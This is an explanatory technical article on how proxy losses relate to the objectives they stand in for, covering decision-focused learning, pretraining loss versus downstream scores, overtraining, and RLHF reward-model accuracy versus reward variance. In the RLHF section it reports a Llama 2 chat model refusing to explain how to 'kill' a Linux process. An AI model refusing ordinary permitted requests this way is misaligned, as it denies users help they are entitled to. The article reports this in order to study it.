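
SPO+ ranks the models in the same order as regret and in the opposite order to squared error. In this example it simplifies to max(0, 1 − 2 × predicted gap), which is zero once the predicted gap is at least half the true one. Its gradient can also be used to correct model A's choice of route. A gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the prediction for route 1 by 0.2 and raises the prediction for route 2 by 0.2, and the new predictions, 10.4 and 10.7, lead to the faster route.

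Elmachtoub and Grigas show that binary classification is a special case of their framework. In that case, regret becomes the error rate and SPO+ becomes the hinge loss, apart from the scale of the scores. SPO+ is therefore still a proxy, though closer than squared error, and it has the same weakness as the hinge loss when the model is restricted.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimising SPO+ also minimises regret if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average and a single decision is best for that average. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, Grigas (2021) reports bounds that also cover models close to the minimum, where a small excess SPO+ loss limits the excess regret.

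These results need conditions on the costs because SPO+ can favour the wrong decision when costs are skewed. Suppose route 2 is one minute faster on four days out of five but ten minutes slower on the fifth, and the commuter cannot tell in advance which kind of day it is. The average gap is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 minutes, so she should always take route 1. Squared error is lowest at a predicted gap of 1.2, which gives the right choice. The average SPO+ loss is 4.24 at that gap but 2.2 at its minimum, where the predicted gap is −0.5. If she used a model trained on SPO+, she would therefore take route 2 every day.

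Predicting the average cost minimises expected squared error, whether or not the costs are symmetric. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that least squares is therefore also consistent, so consistency cannot show that SPO+ is better. They expected SPO+ to have an advantage when the model is restricted. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses SPO+ because regret is generally non-convex and hard to optimise directly.

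### Where decision-focused training gains

To see how a restricted model changes the comparison, suppose a traffic sensor gives a reading of 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally often. Route 1 is one minute faster at readings of 0, 1 and 2, and 21 minutes faster at a reading of 3. The model must predict this time difference with a straight-line function of the reading.

| Sensor reading | True gap | Least-squares line | Another line |
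|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 15 | 13 |

The least-squares line has the lowest total squared error of any line, 120, but it leads to the wrong route at a reading of 0. The other line has a total squared error of 144 and always leads to the right route. Its SPO+ loss is zero because every predicted gap is at least half the true gap. A more flexible model could fit all four gaps exactly, and then the choice of loss would not matter.

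Elmachtoub and Grigas found the same pattern in a simulated shortest-path problem. A linear model predicted the cost of each of 40 road segments from five inputs, while the true costs followed a polynomial whose degree ranged from 1 to 8. At degrees 1 and 2, least squares and SPO+ performed about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally led to lower-cost routes.

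Mandi and colleagues later compared ten decision-focused methods with ordinary prediction training on seven problems, running each method with ten random seeds. One problem, selecting a subset of items, had no prediction-trained baseline, so this table summarises the other six.

| Problem | Prediction model | SPO+ compared with prediction training | Other decision-focused methods |
|---|---|---|---|
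| Shortest path on a grid | Linear | Slightly worse for linear costs, better for strongly nonlinear ones | Clearly worse for linear costs, mostly better for strongly nonlinear ones |
| Choosing investments | Linear | Slightly better, except when returns were linear | Four methods did worse |
| Shortest path on a game map | Convolutional network | Better | All those tested did better |
| Scheduling around energy prices | Linear | Better | Mixed |
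| Choosing items for a knapsack | Linear | Better | Mixed |
| Matching articles by citation | Neural network | Clearly better in one of three versions | Two methods did better in the other versions |

No method was best on every problem, though SPO+ was consistently robust. The matching results have little practical value, since relative regret was above 80% for every method. In the investment problem, four methods designed for linear constraints did worse than the baseline, probably because the risk constraint is quadratic. Switching to a decision-focused loss can therefore lead to worse decisions.

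Mandi and colleagues deliberately used simple prediction models in several of the benchmark's problems to see how the methods perform when predictions are inaccurate, which favours decision-focused training. But they also chose the settings for every method, including the baseline, by regret on validation data, which helped the baseline by tuning it partly to the target. Using regret to choose between models takes much less computation than using it in every training step, and it needs no gradient.

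In the scheduling problem, training with SPO+ or any of three other methods took almost 100 times as long per epoch as ordinary training, because these methods solve the scheduling problem again for each example. The hardest version took about 0.1 seconds to solve, so one pass through 1,000 examples would take about 100 seconds for the solver alone. Some methods save time by reusing stored solutions and solving the problem afresh in only about 5% of cases. One of them, MAP, had regret as low as SPO+'s on most of the problems.

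*DT²* (2026) notes that decision-focused learning generally requires a way to differentiate through the optimisation, which can limit which models developers use. Its method trains a simulator to rank a given set of policies correctly, with few restrictions on the simulator or the policies.

### Where fitting first gains

Ordinary training can lead to better decisions than training on regret if the prediction model can represent the truth. Suppose a shop orders stock each day, and each unit short costs as much as each unit left over. The best order is then the median demand. The developer assumes demand follows a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre.

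Fitting first means estimating the centre by maximum likelihood, which gives the average of past demand, and ordering that amount. Integrated training chooses the centre that would have given the lowest cost on past days, which is the median of past demand. If the bell curve is correct, both estimates approach the same number, but in large samples the variance of the median is about 1.57 times that of the average. For small errors, regret grows with the square of the ordering error, so integrated training has about 57% more regret on average.

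The result reverses if demand doesn't follow a bell curve. Suppose it follows an exponential distribution with an average of 100. The best order is then the median, about 69, and integrated training gets closer to it as the data grow. Fitting first still gives an order of 100 however much data the shop collects, and that order misses demand by an average of about 4.3 more units a day than the median would.

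Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) prove this pattern for a general class of smooth decision problems in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. If the model class contains the true distribution and the sample is large, fitting first is no more likely than integrated training to produce a regret above any given size. Fitting first has this advantage because regret is roughly a quadratic function of the errors in the estimated parameters, and maximum likelihood has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve in large samples. The reverse holds if the model class does not contain the true distribution.

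For decisions with linear costs, such as route choice, the advantage of training on squared error can be larger. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) illustrates this with a model that has one unknown parameter. In the two-route example, such a model could set the gap equal to x − θ, where x is a traffic reading and θ is unknown. If there is no noise and one day's reading of 0.3 comes with a gap of 0.1, then θ must be 0.2. Training on squared error uses this information, while integrated training uses only the cost of the decisions that each θ would have produced. If the nearest readings on either side of 0.2 are 0.1 and 0.3, every θ between them gives the same past decisions, so integrated training cannot determine which is correct.

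Hu and colleagues then added noise and ran 500 simulations at each sample size from 32 to 2,048. Regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/n for fitting first and 1/n^(2/3) for integrated training, where n is the number of examples. Eight times as much data cut regret to about an eighth with fitting first, but only to about a quarter with integrated training. Their theory predicts these rates when near-ties between the best decisions are rare enough. If there is no limit on how common near-ties are, it guarantees essentially the same rate for both methods.

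As with world models, a model trained by ordinary prediction is easier to reuse. Suppose route 1 closes and a third route takes 12 minutes, which both models predict correctly. Model B predicts 20 minutes for route 2, so the commuter takes route 3, which is a minute slower than route 2. With Model A, which predicts 10.5 minutes, she takes route 2. Model B had a perfect SPO+ score for the original decision, so training on that score would not have corrected its prediction for route 2. Mandi and colleagues list performance on related but different decisions as an open question. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining SPO+-type training with least squares to avoid strange predictions, which might also help here.

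### What this means for neural networks

A large neural network can approximate a wide range of functions, which should reduce the error from a wrong model class. In theory, then, ordinary training with enough data should do better than training with a decision-focused loss, or at least nearly as well.

Hu and colleagues tested a flexible model, though not a neural network, on a shortest-path problem with costs of degree 5. They compared least squares with SPO+ for three model classes, using 50 to 1,000 examples:

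- With a polynomial model that could represent the true costs, least squares had lower regret.
- With a linear model that could not, SPO+ had lower regret, although its decisions could still be poor in absolute terms.
- With a flexible kernel model, which predicts from the similarity between inputs, least squares had lower regret. It did almost as well as it had with the correct polynomial.

The kernel result is the most relevant to neural networks, but some of the SPO+ kernel model's extra regret could come from incomplete optimisation. Above 500 examples, the researchers had to train it by stochastic gradient descent because their usual solver was too slow. Elmachtoub and Grigas provide separate evidence that flexible models need more data. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on an ordinary prediction loss. The forests did about as well as a linear model trained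 on SPO+ with 5,000 examples, but worse with 1,000 or fewer.

The game-map problem in the survey gives the opposite result. A convolutional network predicted the cost of crossing each square from an image of the terrain, and every decision-focused method that the researchers could run beat training by squared error. The difference grew with the size of the map. Mandi and colleagues explain that on a larger map, the same level of prediction error has more chances to change the route. So a neural network with enough capacity in principle can still make errors that affect the decision after ordinary training.

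To choose between ordinary and decision-focused learning, developers need to know how large their model's remaining errors are and whether those errors change decisions, as well as whether the model is a neural network. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), a more recent paper with the same main title as the survey, still calls for a more systematic understanding of the gap between the two approaches. Developers can train both ways and compare regret on new data. They can also try a larger model or more data instead of a new loss.

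### Training on the evaluation metric

Researchers in machine translation faced a similar choice between an easy loss and the score they reported. In the mid-2010s, they usually trained a model to predict each word of a human translation from the correct words before it. They evaluated whole translations with BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. At test time, the model also had to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, which it had never done in training.

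Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, addressed both problems by training on BLEU itself, or on ROUGE, a similar score for summaries. These scores have no usable gradient because they depend on discrete words. The researchers used REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that needs only the score:

1. Sample a complete translation from the model.
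2. Calculate its score and subtract a baseline, such as the score that the model usually gets.
3. Raise the probability of the sampled words if the result is positive and lower it if the result is negative, in proportion to its size.

On average, these updates follow the gradient of the expected score, but individual updates are noisy. Suppose a model has one parameter, which controls how often it produces a good translation. Good translations score 1, bad ones score 0, and there is no baseline. If half the translations are good, the standard deviation of a single update is as large as its average. If only one in 100 is good, the standard deviation is about ten times the average, and reducing it to a tenth of the average would require averaging nearly 10,000 samples.

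A model that starts by choosing words at random almost never produces a good translation. MIXER, the algorithm of Ranzato and colleagues, therefore starts with a model trained by ordinary word prediction and gradually shifts to training it on its own output. Training on the proxy first makes training on the metric feasible. RLHF later used the same order for general-purpose language models, with a learned reward model in place of BLEU.

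Training on the metric also gives less information per example. A 20-word reference translation gives the model 20 words to predict, but a sampled translation gets only one score, which doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. Decision-focused learning has a similar problem. Mandi and colleagues report that REINFORCE-type gradients can make training unstable, and they cite a delivery-routing project in which decision-focused training had no advantage. The project's researchers attributed this to having fewer than 200 training examples.

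In 2019, Huang and colleagues proposed a compromise called adaptive loss alignment. The main model still learns from a smooth loss, but a second algorithm uses reinforcement learning to adjust that loss during training so that the evaluation metric improves on a validation set. For example, if a classifier often confuses two classes and the metric penalises this heavily, the algorithm could increase the loss for that confusion. The noisy signal from the metric updates only the parameters of the loss, while ordinary gradients still update the model's own parameters. Huang and colleagues tested the method on classification and on learning similarity measures. Because the validation set now influences training, developers need separate data for a fair final test.

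Both methods assume that the metric is worth optimising. BLEU is itself a proxy for the quality that readers care about, and a correct translation can score badly for using different words from the reference. Training on BLEU removes the mismatch between word prediction and BLEU but leaves the one between BLEU and good translation, which strong optimisation may make worse. The same applies to regret when it omits something that matters. If the commuter also cares about tolls, a model with zero regret in minutes can still send her along the wrong road.

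## Does lower training loss make a better language model?

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The loss is the average cross-entropy per token. Most users want the model to answer questions or write programs, so this loss is a proxy for those abilities.

Two more stages usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own answers. For math problems, a program can assign the reward by checking the final answer.

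Developers often start each training stage from the model that scored best at the end of the previous one. Pretraining loss then serves as a proxy for results after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning scores for results after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues note in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) that separate teams often handle fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each with its own performance measure. A team can therefore improve its own measure and still give the next team a worse starting point.

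### Large differences in loss

When two models differ a lot in loss, the one with the lower loss usually does better on tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Across all the runs, average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve against validation loss, so the loss was enough to predict the accuracy, whatever the model's size or training method.

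These models' accuracy was close to random on other benchmarks, such as school mathematics and programming, so the researchers instead measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct answer. The runs again fell on a single curve. This second result is weaker evidence because it compares one prediction loss with another. Neither result covers what happens after fine-tuning.

### Models with similar loss

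Training loss is a less reliable guide when the models being compared have similar losses. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found that models with the same pretraining loss could perform differently on later tasks, especially when the loss was near its minimum. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and models trained for longer did better than earlier checkpoints, even after the loss had stopped falling. Standard training also produced better models than a deliberately adversarial method that reached the same loss.

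Liu and colleagues explain this by the implicit bias of training. Many parameter settings give the same loss, and the training algorithm tends to reach some rather than others. One alternative predictor is the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the parameters move away from their current values. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) lists curvature among the proposed alternatives but notes that developers still widely use pretraining loss to choose between models.

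Recent studies have found cases where a model with lower loss performs worse. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide model of 64 layers with a narrower one of 256 layers, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models with different amounts of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, and then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to be more accurate, but three of the five groups of models contained exceptions.

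### More pretraining, worse results after fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, asked whether a model can become worse to build on simply because it has had more pretraining. They used OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters whose developers had released checkpoints from the whole of its training. The researchers fine-tuned these checkpoints on three datasets:

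- Anthropic-HH contains 180,000 instructions and responses.
- TULU is a mixture of instruction data, from which they took 200,000 examples.
- LLaVA teaches a language model to follow instructions about images.

For each checkpoint, they chose the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They then tested the models on the fine-tuning task and on general benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

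Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall performance matched that of a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

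The decline did not appear in every test. After fine-tuning on images, scores on image tasks kept improving with more pretraining, while some general language scores fell. Springer and colleagues also saw no decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but these models may not have trained for long enough to show it. OLMo-1B began to decline after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while a 7-billion-parameter model reaches only about 430 per parameter at 3 trillion. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to show it. They leave open whether the larger model would decline with more training.

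The OLMo-1B drops are also small, and all the checkpoints came from one pretraining run. The researchers averaged over three fine-tuning runs, but this does not show how much the result would vary across pretraining runs. The checkpoints also differed in more than their number of training tokens, because developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining.

### Growing sensitivity to changes

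To remove this last difference, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary web text. The noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

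A simple approximation shows how this can cancel the benefit of pretraining. Near the end of pretraining, if fine-tuning moves the parameters a distance d, the pretraining loss rises by roughly ½ × curvature × d². Here are three checkpoints with invented numbers:

| Checkpoint | Loss before fine-tuning | Curvature | Loss after a move of 1 | Loss after a move of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.60 | 0.2 | 2.70 | 2.63 |
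| Middle | 2.50 | 0.3 | 2.65 | 2.54 |
| Late | 2.45 | 0.5 | 2.70 | 2.51 |

The late checkpoint is the best before fine-tuning and after a move of 0.5. After a move of 1, it is no better than the early checkpoint, because its greater sensitivity cancels its initial advantage. Developers can therefore reduce the damage with a smaller learning rate, but the model may then learn too little of the new task.

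Springer and colleagues tested this trade-off by choosing the learning rate that worked best for each new task. Among the six tasks they highlight for the 30-million-parameter model, long pretraining still eventually made the model worse at predicting web text in four cases and worse at the new task itself in two. They also found that the approximation underestimates the damage from large changes, so curvature is only part of the explanation.

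Their theoretical analysis uses a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one after another. Fine-tuning can disturb only the features that the network has already learned, so the more it has learned, the more fine-tuning can disturb. If the new task is different enough and nothing limits how much fine-tuning changes the network, longer pretraining eventually makes the fine-tuned network worse at its original task.

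### Later tests of overtraining

Several studies in 2026 supported the idea of growing sensitivity, although some changed the explanation. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the original researchers, found the same pattern in models of 20 to 150 million parameters. Their paper, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, also tested a training method called SAM. At each step, SAM moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. This favours regions where the loss stays low even if the parameters change.

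Models trained with SAM had a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss but kept more of their abilities after fine-tuning. In a 60-million-parameter model, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.1 after SAM pretraining, compared with 0.5 after standard pretraining. SAM also did better among checkpoints with equal pretraining loss, so its advantage did not come merely from slower training. In a 1-billion-parameter model, a short period of SAM near the end of pretraining reduced the decline in general ability after mathematics fine-tuning by 31%.

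In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that lowering the learning rate during pretraining causes the sensitivity. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept a constant learning rate for most of its pretraining. Its sensitivity stayed flat during that time and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. The damage from fine-tuning increased at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They also measured how far performance dropped after fine-tuning, and a model that drops further from a higher starting point can still finish ahead.

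The learning rate does not obviously explain all of Springer's results. In the controlled experiments, every model finished with a learning rate of zero, yet models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so those experiments do not fully separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of more tokens.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the learning rate directly. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with different learning-rate schedules, then fine-tuned each model at the learning rate that worked best for it. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter results, in points relative to the best schedule that lowers the learning rate.

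| Schedule | Final learning rate | Pretraining loss above the lowest | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% of peak | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Cosine | 0% | 0.008 | −0.1 |
| Cosine | 10% | 0.009 | −0.3 |
| Linear | 10% | 0.013 | −0.6 |
| Constant, then lowered | 0% | 0.014 | −0.3 |
| Constant, then lowered | 10% | 0.019 | −0.8 |
| Constant throughout | 100% | 0.127 | +1.1 |

Among the six schedules that lower the learning rate, loss predicts the score well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between lower loss and a higher score. Adding the constant schedule, which has by far the worst loss but the best score, reduces the correlation to 0.18. A developer who compared only the six usual schedules would have had good reason to trust loss as a proxy and would have missed the best-scoring one. The score differences are small, but the constant schedule also came first in the 1-billion-parameter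 models, by 0.3 points.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and fine-tuning, using selected high-quality data. Yano and colleagues found that models scored best before fine-tuning when the learning rate was constant in pretraining and lowered in mid-training. But keeping the rate constant in both stages gave better scores after fine-tuning, by 0.8 and 2.5 points in the two model sizes.

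The fine-tuning method also affects how much overtraining degrades a model. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) returned to the OLMo-1B checkpoints and found that switching gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss reduced the degradation, as did mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. The harm from overtraining is therefore well supported in small models, but its severity depends on choices that developers can change. Too few tests have been run on larger models to show whether it affects them at the token budgets their developers use.

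### Average loss and long answers

Sensitivity to fine-tuning is one reason that a lower loss can mislead. Another is that an average over tokens does not show how often the model gets an entire answer right. Suppose a test has ten questions, each with one correct answer of 100 tokens:

- Model G gives every correct token a probability of 0.99.
- Model H gives every correct token a probability of 0.999, except for one token in the tenth answer, which it gives a probability of one in a billion.

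| | Average token loss | Questions solved with one attempt | Questions solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 0.010 | 37% | 99% |
| Model H | 0.022 | 81% | 90% |

Model G has less than half the loss of Model H, but its small errors on each token accumulate, so it writes a fully correct answer with a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Model H writes each of nine answers correctly about 90% of the time and almost never writes the tenth correctly. A single token in the tenth answer accounts for most of Model H's loss but makes it fail only that question.

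With ten attempts per question and a way to recognise a correct answer, Model G becomes the better choice. It has a reasonable chance on every question, while more attempts do not help Model H on the tenth question. Which model is better therefore depends on the number of attempts, so a single average loss cannot rank them correctly in both cases.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that does depend on the number of attempts, N. Their coverage profile is the share of answers y, drawn from the data, for which

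p_data(y | x) / p_model(y | x) ≥ N

where x is the question. These are answers that the model makes at least N times rarer than they are in the data, so N attempts will often miss them. Despite the name, a lower value is better. In the example, the data always contain the correct answer. For N = 2, the value is 100% for Model G, which gives each answer a probability of 37%, and 10% for Model H. For N = 10, it is zero for Model G and still 10% for Model H. The measure puts the models in the right order both times.

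Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of best-of-N, which samples N answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest task-specific reward. Reinforcement learning probably needs some form of coverage too, because it cannot reward a correct answer that the model never writes, but the theory for this is less complete.

Low loss does give some guarantee of coverage. For N of at least e (about 2.72), the coverage profile is at most KL / (ln N − 1), where KL is the divergence between the data and the model over whole answers. For Model G, KL is about 1, so the bound guarantees a coverage profile of 10% or less only at about 63,000 attempts, although the actual profile is already zero at N = 3.

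The guarantee gets weaker for long answers because KL usually grows with length. However, a high KL does not always mean poor coverage. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of a type missing from the training data, and the model gives it a probability of zero. KL is then infinite, but the model misses only 0.1% of answers.

Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task where they could calculate both KL and coverage. KL improved throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but coverage was the better predictor for large N. KL grew in proportion to answer length, while coverage at the end of training did not depend on length.

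The paper also partly defends next-token training. Its main theorem shows that this training can improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, which helps explain why a model can be useful even when its loss over whole answers looks poor. The theory assumes that the training data already include good answers to the task. Developers cannot calculate coverage for ordinary text because they do not know its true probabilities, so Chen and colleagues propose choosing checkpoints by a tournament that compares the probabilities different models give to the same data. In their graph task, this method selected better models for best-of-N than minimising KL did.

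### Fine-tuning scores and reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues tested whether models that score higher after fine-tuning also score higher after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned hundreds of models on solutions to mathematics problems, then trained them with reinforcement learning, and measured their average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama 3 8B, the score after fine-tuning accounted for only 43% of the variation in the final score.

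Repeated training data caused some of the difference. Eight passes through the same examples used four times as much computation as two passes and gave a better fine-tuning score, but a worse result after reinforcement learning. With a fixed budget, however, two passes through half the examples usually beat one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

The choice of examples also mattered. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved quickly during fine-tuning but ended up performing much worse than models trained on a random selection. Short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so they are easier to learn, but the model may learn less from them about hard problems.

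A model with higher accuracy can be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Suppose model J always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while model K solves each question 40% of the time. Model J is more accurate, at 50% against 40%, but reinforcement learning can do little to improve it because it never produces a correct answer to the questions it fails. Model K sometimes produces a correct answer to each question, and training can make those answers more likely.

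Kang and colleagues therefore tested pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct. Pass@64 is 50% for model J and almost 100% for model K. They also tested the loss on held-out examples from the fine-tuning data, which rises when the model overfits. This table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual results after reinforcement learning.

| What the researchers varied | Model | Prediction from accuracy | From held-out loss | From pass@64 |
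|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | Not applicable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | Not applicable | 0.98 |

Accuracy after fine-tuning was a fair guide, but both alternatives were better. Held-out loss is only useful for comparing models trained on the same kind of data, because otherwise the test differs for each model. For such models, a prediction loss was a better proxy than accuracy on the benchmarks that the developers wanted to improve.

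The researchers also tested how accurately each measure predicted the final score itself. They fitted a line to half the models and applied it to the others. For Llama 3 8B, when they varied the amount of data and the number of passes, accuracy explained 57% of the variation in the final score, held-out loss 88%, and pass@64 87%. For Mistral, held-out loss explained 79% and pass@64 57%, but the standard errors were 26 and 32 points, so the difference between the two is uncertain.

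Measuring pass@64 requires at least 64 answers to every question. This takes a lot of computing power when answers are long, but it can still save computing power overall, because a single reinforcement-learning run in this study took up to five days. The results cover only mathematics and one reinforcement-learning algorithm. The researchers left a third model, Qwen3 4B, out of the correlations. Its fine-tuning scores varied widely, but its score after reinforcement learning hardly changed when they gave it more fine-tuning examples.

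## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is justified. Where a program cannot judge the answer, developers use RLHF, in which a reward model supplies the reward. They usually measure a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks in the right order. Very inaccurate reward models train bad policies, but among reasonably accurate ones, accuracy has been a poor predictor of which will train the best policy.

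### How RLHF works

Developers usually start RLHF from a language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The method then has three steps:

1. Collect preferences. People, or sometimes another language model, compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Train the reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. Training lowers the average of log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over all the comparisons.
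3. Train the policy. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The loss in step 2 comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the predicted probability of that choice is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

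In step 3, the policy π maximises

average reward − λ × KL(π, starting model)

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps the policy keep the abilities it learned earlier. Developers can also skip step 3 and use the reward model for best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged.

### Three measures with no fixed link

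The three decoupled parts that Lambert and Calandra count in RLHF each have their own measure. The reward model has a preference loss, the policy has an average reward, and the finished model has scores on evaluations such as tests of knowledge or chat. Developers can improve the first two numbers and still see the third get worse. Each pair of parts involves its own assumption:

- Between the reward model and the policy, developers assume that a rising reward means an improving policy. With large models they often spend extra computing power looking for stable runs in which the reward keeps rising, which can make a mismatch more likely.
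- Between the reward model and the evaluations, developers assume that agreement with recorded preferences will carry over to what users need. Reward models often reach at most 60–75% accuracy on held-out preferences, and Lambert and Calandra call for research into the highest accuracy that such data allow.
- Between the policy and the evaluations, developers assume that training on the reward will not damage abilities missing from the preference data. Lambert and Calandra think this link contributes least to the mismatch but is the easiest place to see it, by comparing evaluation scores with the reward during training.

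One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. They suggest that the reward model scored cautious phrases too highly and that training then pushed the chat model toward them.

Lambert and Calandra wrote a position paper without experiments, so they did not measure the correlation across any of the three links or test whether a mismatch caused the failures they describe. They also discuss direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference data without a separate reward model. DPO combines two of the three parts, but it still depends on the choice of preference data and evaluations.

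### Why accuracy is not enough

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares accuracy with reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers that the policy writes to a prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers, so it depends on how far apart the scores are, whereas accuracy depends only on their order.

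Suppose a policy has four possible answers to a prompt. It writes three of them equally often and almost never writes the fourth.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/3 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | about 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | about 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | almost 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, while model B misranks two by putting answer 2 above answer 3 and answer 4 above answer 1. Both models' rewards span the full range from 0 to 1, but most of model A's range lies between answer 4 and the other answers. Model A's reward variance is about 0.00007, compared with 0.20 for model B.

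To see how this affects training, suppose the policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, so an answer with a higher logit is more likely. The gradient of the average score with respect to an answer's logit is

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Model A's average score is 0.99, so its gradient for answers 1 to 3 is (−0.0033, 0, 0.0033). Model B's average score is 0.63, and its gradient is (−0.211, 0.122, 0.089). The gradient of the true reward is (−0.167, 0, 0.167). Answer 4 adds almost nothing to these gradients because its probability is close to zero.

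By the earlier condition, the effect of one small step on the true reward depends on the dot product of the training gradient and the true gradient. This is 0.0011 for model A and 0.05 for model B, so the first step with model B raises the true reward 45 times as fast. Model A's gradient points in exactly the right direction, with a cosine of 1, but model B's gradient is about 55 times as long, which more than makes up for its lower cosine of 0.82.

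Model B's advantage would not last. With exact gradients and unlimited time, training on model A would lead the policy to choose answer 3, which has a true reward of 1. Training on model B would lead it to choose answer 2, whose true reward of 0.5 is no better than the policy's average at the start.

Model A is also better for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. With 16 samples, the policy will almost certainly write answers 2 and 3 at least once each. Best-of-N then selects answer 3 with model A and answer 2 with model B. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N.

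Unlike accuracy, the preference loss depends on how far apart the scores are. On pairs drawn from the three likely answers, the average loss is 0.69 for model A, barely better than giving every answer the same score, and 0.47 for model B. A developer who compared the two models by their loss on the policy's own answers would have chosen model B, which trains the policy faster.

### What the theorems prove

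Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes progress slow whatever the accuracy. For any chosen improvement in average reward, the training time is at least

constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

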